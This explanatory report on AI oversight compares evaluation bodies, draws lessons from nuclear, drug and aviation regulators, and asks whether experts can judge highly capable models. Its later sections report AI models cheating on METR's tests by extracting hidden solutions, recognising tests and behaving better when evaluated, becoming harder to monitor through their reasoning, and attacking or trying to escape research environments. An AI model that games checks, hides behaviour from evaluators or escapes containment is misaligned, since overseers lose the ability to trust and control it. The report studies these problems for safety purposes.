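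The Act requires a committee to have a written charter, balanced membership and safeguards against improper influence from special interests or the officials who appoint its members. The committee must announce its meetings and normally hold them in public, though it can close them to discuss classified information or trade secrets. It must also keep minutes and make its papers available. A federal official approves the agenda, attends every meeting and can adjourn it. The committee ends after two years unless its charter is renewed or a statute provides otherwise.

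Part-time members are also subject to the federal rules on conflicts of interest. The government can waive these rules if it decides that its need for a member's expertise outweighs the potential conflict, but it must release the waiver on request. Waivers could become the normal route onto an AI committee, so the Advisory Board's independence would depend heavily on how often the Secretary granted them.

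The Act does not protect members from dismissal. When a presidential committee publishes a report to the president, he must tell Congress within a year what he will do about its recommendations or why he will do nothing. The Act requires no such response to committees that advise a department. Congress could extend the duty to an AI board and shorten the deadline to, say, 60 days.

### How the bodies compare

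The table includes existing bodies and two that appear only in bills. The entry for IVOs follows the July text of the FRONTIER Act, not Trahan's November outline.

| Body | Appointment | Removal | Funding | Access to models | Publication | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Commerce Department | The department, and in practice the White House | Congress, each year | By agreement, or freely if the weights are public | White House officials halted most model assessments in June 2026 | None |
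| UK AI Security Institute | British government | British government, under civil service rules | British government | By agreement | Selected results | None |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | The Commission decides on renewal every two years | The Commission, for tasks it requests | Only through the Commission | Opinions, except confidential material | The AI Office must act on an alert or close it, but need not explain a closure |
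| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Fixed three-year terms | United Nations | None | Annual report | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments backed the chair | Governments could end their support | Mainly the British government | None by right | Yes, and the writers control the text | None |
| IVO | The developer chooses from licensed bodies | The developer can switch; the Under Secretary can revoke the licence | The developer | Required by law, within "reasonable" security limits | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | The developer must reply within 14 days; the Secretary need not act |
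| Sanders–Casar Advisory Board | Not specified in the sponsors' summary | Not specified | Presumably the department | Not specified | Meetings normally public under the 1972 Act | None specified |
| Evaluators invited by a company, such as METR | The company | The company, unless a contract prevents it | Varies; METR took no fee but used OpenAI's models free | The company decides | The company may remove confidential material | None |

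## What does the record of nuclear, drug and aviation regulators show?

America's AI testing centre, its British counterpart and the EU's scientific panel have not existed long enough to show whether trained examiners and outside scientists make a technology safer. The regulators of nuclear power, medicines and airliners have operated for decades. The nuclear regulator has a permanent scientific committee, the drug regulator asks outside experts to vote, and the aviation regulator lets manufacturers do much of the checking. People now propose all three arrangements for AI.

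### A scientific committee with a place in the law

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build and run a reactor. Under its older procedure, the company submits a preliminary safety analysis to apply for a construction permit, then applies for an operating licence when the plant is nearly finished. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Sets Stage for Advanced Nuclear with New Part 53 Rule*, 92 of the country's operating reactors got their licences this way. A newer procedure combines the two permissions, so officials settle most safety questions before construction. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia were the first reactors to use it.

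The older procedure lets a company start building before the design is final, which helps with a new technology. But by the time officials decide whether the plant may run, the company has spent billions, which puts them under heavy pressure to approve it. An AI regulator that licensed training first and release later would face similar pressure once a developer had paid for the training run.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards examines applications at both stages. Congress gave it this role in 1957 after a dispute over Fermi 1, a reactor of a new type planned near Detroit. The committee, which was not yet established by law, had reported in 1956 that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, issued the construction permit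 anyway and tried to keep the report confidential. Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

Since 1957 the committee has had to review every application to build or operate a power reactor, and its report goes into the public record unless it contains classified information. It also advises on whether proposed safety standards are adequate, according to the statute quoted on the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page. The commissioners appoint the members for four-year terms and can reject their advice, but they must consult the committee, and the public can see when they have overruled it.

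The committee seems to have made the regulator more careful. In 1966, for example, its members worried that melted fuel from the larger reactors then on order could break through the containment building. They pressed for better emergency cooling, which became a central part of American reactor safety. The committee's effect on the industry's safety record is hard to estimate because no comparable American reactors went without its review.

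### Faster licences and a smaller committee

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), which criticises the commission for guarding against the most remote risks without enough regard for the harm such caution can do. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, but only two authorised since have entered commercial operation. The regulator is only part of the reason. Utilities also cancelled many reactors in the 1970s and 1980s because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and construction costs rose.

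The order requires a final decision on a new reactor within 18 months. Some evidence from medicine suggests that such deadlines can be dangerous. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, disputed some of their data.

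The order also caps the fees that the NRC can collect for each review. The companies it regulates pay nearly all of its budget, partly through annual fees and partly through hourly charges for work on their applications. Trump complains that hourly charges reward slow work, but a cap penalises the NRC for long reviews. At $300 an hour, close to the NRC's usual rate, a cap of $15 million covers 50,000 hours. If reviewers find an unexplained weakness after 48,000 hours, the applicant will pay for only 2,000 more, however long the problem takes to solve. An annual levy on AI developers that didn't depend on how long each review took would avoid both problems.

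The order told the NRC to reduce the safeguards committee to the minimum its statute requires and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". A rule published on 17 November 2026 implements these changes. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the NRC will no longer have to send licence renewal applications to the committee, and the committee will stop its three-yearly reviews of safety research. The committee now has nine members, and the new minimum is seven. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

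Supporters argue that the NRC's advisory committee should spend its time on new designs. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, said in a statement that the rule reflects the committee's mission, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The financial case is weaker, since the NRC estimates savings of about $390,000 a year, little more than the full cost of employing one engineer.

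The rule also abolishes a right that would be valuable to an AI panel. Until now the committee could recommend that the NRC write a new safety rule, and the commissioners had to reply within 90 days. The NRC could remove this duty without asking Congress because it was only in the agency's regulations. The committee's review of new reactor applications survives because it is in the statute, but it too may shrink. *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) reports that in November the House passed a bill on the committee's role, which is now before the Senate. The bill's supporters want the committee to look only at novel, safety-significant questions of reactor design that it has not already dealt with.

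Such a committee also relies on the agency's staff, who do most of the analysis it reads. Nine good scientists can notice that an analysis is missing, but they can't do the work of several hundred engineers. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that the NRC lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior experts, and hired 59. According to an internal document described in *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026), the NRC has also proposed cutting its annual inspection hours at existing plants by 40%, although the inspectors stationed at each plant would stay.

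In October the NRC began to let applicants reuse test results from the Energy and Defense Departments. Critics fear that secrecy around military data could prevent a proper civilian review, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The NRC replied that it would still judge every application independently. A civilian AI regulator that relied on the NSA's classified tests would have the same difficulty with secrecy.

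### How often does the FDA follow its scientists?

The FDA approves new medicines and usually decides whether to consult an advisory committee. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined all 409 meetings of the agency's drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched 262 (88%) of the 298 votes on approvals and safety measures that could be compared with a decision. The results for new drugs depend on when the comparison is made.

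| Votes on new drugs | Committee in favour | Committee against |
|---|---|---|
| FDA decision matched the vote after one year | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) |
| FDA decision matched the vote by 30 November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Median time from vote to approval, for approved drugs | 74 days | 700 days |

The overall rate of agreement may overstate the committees' influence. Most votes were favourable, so an agency that approved every drug without reading the votes would have matched 147 of the 207 in the later count, or 71%. The difference in approval rates is more informative. The FDA eventually approved 97% of the drugs its advisers supported and 33% of those they opposed. A negative vote was also associated with a long delay.

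That doesn't prove that the votes changed the FDA's decisions. The advisers saw much of the same evidence as the agency's staff and may simply have reached the same conclusion. The FDA also chooses the question and can add temporary members with relevant expertise to vote at a particular meeting, as Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. A yes-or-no vote also may not show how much doubt the members had. If an AI panel voted seven to four that a model was safe enough, officials would need to know how confident the majority was.

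When the FDA approved a drug that an advisory committee had opposed, it often had new trial results, but it rarely asked the committee to review them. Committee meetings also fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and Daval and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the share of new drugs reviewed by a committee before approval fell from more than half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. Consultation declined even though the FDA has had to give reasons since 2007 when it approves a new active ingredient without consulting a committee, so a duty to explain is evidently too weak to make an agency seek advice it doesn't want.

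### Aducanumab

The best-known conflict between the FDA and its advisers concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 the company stopped two large trials because an early analysis predicted that both would fail. When more data came in, one trial appeared to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22%, while the other showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

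The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on different grounds. Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency decided that removing it was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. A congressional investigation in 2022 criticised the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen and failing to keep proper records of their contacts.

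The negative vote may still have had some effect. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen dropped it in 2024. The FDA's reasoning about amyloid later gained some support when a related drug, lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in a large trial. But the agency had approved the first drug on grounds that its advisers never voted on. An AI regulator could do the same by asking a panel whether a model is safe and then approving it because a rival country has a similar one. A law could prevent this by requiring the regulator to return to the panel whenever its reasons change.

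### Do advisers with financial ties vote differently?

Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied drug committee votes from 1997 to 2011 and found that members whose only financial tie was to the company under review were more likely to vote for its product. Members with ties to both that company and its competitors showed no such bias. An earlier study by Peter Lurie and colleagues covered meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found at least one declared conflict of interest at 73% of them. Excluding members with conflicts would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting.

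These results suggest that a few members with conflicts of interest rarely decide a vote by themselves, though they can when it is close. They also suggest that an AI panel should worry more about a scientist who consults for one developer than about one who has worked with several. Neither study could measure payments that came later. In 2018 the journal *Science* reported that 40 of 107 doctors who had voted on a group of approved drugs later received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers or their competitors. A declaration of interests on the day of the vote would not have included this money. The payments may have had nothing to do with the votes, since companies want to work with leading specialists.

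### How Boeing's employees checked the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it authorises employees of the manufacturer to do much of the work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that replacing them would take 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year. But they have to protect the public's interest while the company pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

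On 8 March 2017 the FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of the 737 according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Its engines were larger and further forward than those of the previous model, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle between the wing and the airflow. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly force the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

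This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Democratic staff wrote the inquiry's report. Boeing said it had cooperated and had learned "many hard lessons", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

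The inquiry found warnings that should have reached the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Designers assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more scrutiny and pilot training. An employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, and the FAA later left more of its review to the company. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own technical experts, as Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes.

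After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. Officials counted on pilots to handle the fault while Boeing worked on the software, so the agency let the aircraft keep flying. The second crash came about three months after the analysis.

Another official inquiry, by a committee the transportation secretary appointed, concluded in January 2020 that delegation was appropriate and the certification system effective. Both inquiries can be partly right. Delegation had worked for decades on familiar technology, where FAA staff knew which questions to ask. It failed on a new system because the people who understood its importance worked for Boeing, not the FAA. AI regulators would have the same gap in knowledge with nearly every new model.

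### What changed after the crashes

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and can't overpower the pilots. A month later Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose information about safety-critical systems. The FAA now has to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and a supervisor who interferes with that employee's work can be fined. The FAA may not delegate a finding about a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond.

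It is too early to say how well these changes work. A group of experts reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, opportunities to retaliate against employees who act for the FAA. In January of that year, a panel blew off a new MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. That was a manufacturing failure, whereas the 2020 law was mainly about design. The FAA responded by limiting production and putting more inspectors in the factories.

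Protecting employees who act for the state is probably the most useful of these changes for AI. A developer's own staff will do much of the testing under any law, because they have the computers and know the model. A regulator could choose some of them, give them a direct line to its officials and punish managers who pressure them. State-licensed private verifiers would be more independent, but they too would depend on the developer to tell them what is new.

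### Which lessons carry over to AI?

Nuclear, drug and aviation regulators use agreed measures of harm. An aircraft maker, for instance, must show that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which in practice means less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing this directly to 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and a second fails independently at the same rate, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰). MCAS, the flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, lacked this protection because it relied on one sensor.

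The calculation is much less reliable for AI, because the parts don't fail independently. Suppose a model obeys one malicious request in 1,000, and a second model that monitors it misses one in 1,000. If their mistakes were independent, one malicious request in a million would get past both. But if the two models learned from similar data, the monitor might miss one in ten of the requests that fool the first model. One in 10,000 would then get through, a hundred times as many. An AI regulator can adopt other regulators' practice of checking whether two safeguards can fail together, but it can't reuse their figures.

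The older regulators also have long records of failures in the industries they supervise, which an AI regulator would have to build from scratch. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, and the FAA usually doesn't penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake. Little of this exists for AI, as the AI auditor August (2026) shows in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*. August found that a university's chatbot had opened students' personal records while answering general questions about the calendar. The engineers fixed the fault but made no official record, because no rule required one. August wants a legal duty to report incidents, registration of frontier models, and audits that cover testing as well as released products.

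Drugs and aircraft also stay largely the same after approval, whereas an AI developer may change a model's instructions, tools or weights every few weeks. A chatbot that was harmless in conversation may become dangerous once it can operate a computer. Aircraft do sometimes change, though, and Boeing had good commercial reasons to present a new system on the MAX as a minor change to an old aircraft. AI developers will have the same reasons if only a "substantially modified" model needs a new review, as in the American AI Security Act. The regulator should decide which changes are substantial, and should count new tools and permissions as well as new training.

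The findings about advice apply most easily to AI, because they concern how officials behave rather than what they regulate. Advisers have more influence if a statute requires the agency to consult them, if their report is public, and if the agency must return to them when its reasons or the evidence change. None of this requires an agreed measure of harm. But the advice will be less certain, so officials who want to ignore it can justify doing so more easily.

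### Should there be an "FDA for AI"?

Geoffrey Hinton has asked for drug-style approval of AI, Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Hinton points out that a company must convince the FDA that a new drug is safe before selling it, which can cost about a billion dollars, and he thinks AI deserves at least as much care. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) also uses clinical trials as a model, arguing that a company should not be the only judge of a product that affects millions of people. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compares his proposal to the FAA instead, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, but he too wants a federal agency that can block unsafe models.

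Critics think approval would be too slow. An analyst interviewed for Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟* says that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, while a newer generation of AI models replaces the last in six months. He also says that only the richest companies could afford the process, and he would rather make developers buy insurance and pay for the harm they cause. The comparison exaggerates the delay, because most of those ten years go into research and trials. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, and on urgent ones within six. But even six months would be a long time for AI. Requiring approval only above a high threshold could protect small companies. Insurance would not work well for the worst risks, because no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions.

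Others doubt that the government could be trusted with the decision. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standards and audits instead of a regulator controlled by the White House. The FDA has a similar weakness, since the president can dismiss its commissioner at any time. Dean Ball, a former White House official, argued in June in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the United States already had a form of compulsory approval but no standard for passing. He predicted that officials would keep saying no because they didn't know what would make a model safe. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks who would set the criteria even for a narrower rule requiring developers to evaluate a model before using it to build the next one. He would rely mostly on existing industry-specific laws.

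Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a compromise modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund a standards body whose board had a majority of independent experts. They would submit models voluntarily at first, up to 30 days before release, and passing the body's test would become compulsory once the test had proved reliable. This order makes sense, but somebody has to decide when the test is reliable enough, and companies that benefit from the voluntary stage could keep finding reasons to extend it.

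Some objections come from people who know drug regulation well. In a 2024 paper, Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that a simple copy of the FDA would fit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, nobody can yet put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, and many parties may alter or use a model after its developer releases it. They think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval but lists several steps that governments should take before applying it to frontier models.

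Both sides tend to overlook an earlier stage of drug regulation that might suit AI better. A company needs the FDA's permission to sell a drug, but it must also notify the agency before first giving an experimental drug to people. It can generally begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Trials start with a small group, and the company must report serious unexpected side effects during the trials. An AI developer could similarly notify a regulator before letting a new model act on its own inside the company, start with a few closely monitored agents, and report any escape within days. Officials could stop the work before the developer planned a release. Such a rule would have covered the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

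## Can experts judge a system more capable than themselves?

Officials who could stop a developer's early trials would still have to decide when to do so. Drug regulators make the same kind of decision, but a drug can't recognise a clinical trial and behave better during it. Some AI models can already recognise when they are being tested, and a superintelligent system might also have abilities its examiners never thought to test for.

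Experts can sometimes judge work they could not have done themselves. Anyone with a calculator can check the factors of a large number, even if only a powerful computer could find them, and a hospital can measure whether a drug works without understanding how an AI system designed it. But no single result can confirm that a system will never act against the people who run it. Scientists who approved a system would have to rely on its behaviour in tests, its record in limited use, the barriers around it and whatever they understood of its internal calculations.

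### What a test proves

A capability evaluation is much better at proving that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed that it could take over a simulated company network, at least under the conditions of the British institute's tests. If it had failed every time, it might have lacked the skill or held back on purpose, or the testers might have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time.

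Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, give an example of testers underestimating an ability. They measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use when asked directly. Earlier researchers had chosen five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put the same five to every model. Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model, and found that the wording of a fixed set could lower a model's measured skill by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

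A good result can mislead too, because test tasks are tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are scored by computer and involve no other agents, and that few penalise mistakes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than such tests suggest, and that the gap is growing.

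If Naam is right, tests exaggerate how useful models are, but they may not exaggerate how dangerous models are. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few employees a model built to work for long periods. The employees ran into "novel failures not captured" in the company's existing tests. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from those failures. This is a sensible way to improve tests, but it works only if the first failures are mild enough to learn from.

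### When the tests become too easy

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

The method can find the upper limit of a model's ability only if some tasks are too hard for the model. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) also found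 that its results depended more on how it analysed the data as the tasks became too easy. When it corrected one statistical mistake, the figures for recent models fell by up to 20%.

Harder tests are possible but expensive. A safety regulator would care more about near-perfect reliability than about success half the time, and METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. If one expert attempted each task and took three months, timing the experts for a single range would take 75 years of work. At $200,000 a year per expert, that would cost $15 million, one and a half times CAISSI's annual budget. For tasks that only a system far beyond human ability could complete, there would be no human times to compare with.

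Cheating makes the scores even harder to interpret. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR handled the cheating, and METR trusted neither figure. A model may cheat because it can't solve the task or because cheating is quicker, so its score is weak evidence of its skill at the task, though examiners should still consider the cheating itself.

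### Models that recognise tests

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, published an experiment in which they trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert behaviour before acting. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also recognised tests more often, and the researchers showed that this recognition reduced misbehaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes nobody is testing it.

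Newer models are better at recognising tests. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, then asked each model which was which. A model's score can be read as how often it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest.

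A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so these scores are probably an upper limit on what happens in ordinary testing. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The researchers also had to use publicly available conversations, which may differ from a company's real traffic. But some evidence suggests that models do notice unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5's explicit remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

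Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out as they work, but OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models grow more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Good behaviour is therefore ambiguous evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so obviously, because more serious problems would probably have been noticed too. It also said it might worry more about future models with far fewer visible faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. An examiner who reasons this way can never be satisfied by behaviour alone. Li and colleagues suggest publishing, next to each result, how easily the model can recognise that it is being tested, so that readers can discount a good score on an obvious test.

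### How much should a pass reassure anyone?

Suppose a regulator examines 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. Its tests catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. Then 20 dangerous models and 855 safe ones pass, so a model that passes has a 20/875, or about 2.3%, chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before testing.

Now suppose that the dangerous models recognise many of the tests, and the detection rate falls to 30%. Seventy dangerous models pass along with the same 855 safe ones, and the chance that an approved model is dangerous rises to 70/925 = 7.6%. The certificate looks the same, but it has removed only about a quarter of the original risk. In general, if *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false alarms,

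chance of danger after a pass = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The example assumes that every model is either dangerous or safe, that the regulator knows the three rates, and that all dangerous models are equally easy to catch. The last assumption is probably too optimistic. If the most capable models are also the best at recognising tests, the most dangerous models will be among those that pass.

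The share of models assumed to be dangerous before the test matters as much as the quality of the test. With the better test, an expert who thinks that half of all models at some level of ability are dangerous should put the risk after a pass at 17%, while one who thinks that 1% are dangerous should put it at 0.2%. The two experts can therefore disagree about whether to release the model even if they agree about the test.

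A second test helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two independent tests that each catch 80% of dangerous models would together miss only four of the 100, and a model that passed both would have about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. If the tests are similar, a model that can detect one will probably detect the other, so passing both is little more evidence of safety than passing one. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore choose a different kind of evidence, such as a study of the model's internal calculations, over another set of similar questions.

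### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer must argue, with evidence, that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A gap in the argument counts against the developer, so the examiner does not have to find the danger. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal to apply it to the most capable models, during both development and deployment.

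A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones that somebody can check. To show that a model won't help anyone make a biological weapon, for example, a developer might claim that the model lacks certain knowledge, that filters block what it does know, and that staff would notice repeated attempts to bypass the filters. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the developer has to explain why the claims together are enough. The examiner can then concentrate on the weakest claim.

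Feakins and colleagues think that most AI safety cases borrow the name from safety engineering but leave out much of the method. Developers typically argue that a finished system is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because engineers reduced its dangers at every stage of design, and firing birds into it is only one of many checks. A safety case written after the system is finished can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made.

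OpenAI now reviews its models for safety earlier in development. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company says it can't yet fully rely on a model's training to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on containment and monitoring during research. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an earlier OpenAI post that calls complete safety cases an "aspirational north star".

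Outsiders will check parts of OpenAI's argument under agreements it signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR and two groups that study how models work, Transluce and Goodfire. As Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months on claims such as that training did not reward models for working against the company, and that no model has tried to do so during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Specific claims are easier to assess, since one clear counterexample disproves a claim that something has never happened.

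### What would a safety case for superintelligence lack?

In 2024, a group led by Joshua Clymer described four arguments a developer could make that an AI system is safe. The first two are that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe and that the developer can contain it. If neither is true, the developer can argue that the system would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe.

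A developer can't argue that a superintelligent system is too weak to cause serious harm, which is the easiest argument to support with present tests. Containment is hard to prove because testers have to be as resourceful as the system they are trying to contain. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research environment. If they fail, the barriers have held against those models, but nobody can repeat the exercise with the skill of a system that doesn't exist yet. To argue that the system would behave well, a developer would need tests that the system can't recognise as tests, or a reliable way to read its aims from its internal calculations, and neither is available. The developer also couldn't cite a record of similar systems in use, as reactor and aircraft makers normally can.

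A developer could partly avoid this problem by increasing capability in small steps and using experience with each system as evidence about the next. OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar on 30 November. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they want the industry to set limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model.

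Stepwise approval needs a measure of how big each step is. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it regards as its closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Roughly, a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Unlike METR's tasks, ordinary text doesn't suddenly become too easy, and small improvements still show up in the score.

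However, InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity figures are difficult to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its own internal code. A regulator could make scores comparable by running every model on the same secret text, but perplexity would still measure general ability, not danger, so two models with equal scores could differ greatly in how often they deceive people.

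### AI systems as assistants to the examiners

If people can't follow a system's work, they could use other AI systems to examine it. One method is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, human judges answered questions about a story they could not read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate between models that could read it, compared with 60% without help. The judges did not need to know as much as the debaters, because each debater had a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

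Models may also be able to take over slow parts of an examiner's work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate how much human labour had gone into 82 improvements to a program that trains a language model. Its estimate, about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, was close to those two leading contributors gave in interviews. METR considers both estimates very uncertain. Favouritism between related models may also be a smaller problem than expected. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's conversations, each model rated conversations from its own family almost the same as the rest.

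The evidence is less encouraging when a system is much stronger than its overseer. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT modelled four games in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one, and rated the players on the scale used in chess. When the stronger system was rated 400 points higher, a gap at which the better chess player would score about 91%, the overseer succeeded in 52% of debates but only 10% of attempts to find a hidden flaw in computer code. Success rates fell further as the supervised systems became stronger. Because the games were simplified, the exact figures matter less than this downward trend.

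Reading agents were also unreliable in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and models can disagree about the same record. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often treated a set of office tasks as real work, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saw a test. An examiner who consulted only one of these models would have missed the disagreement.

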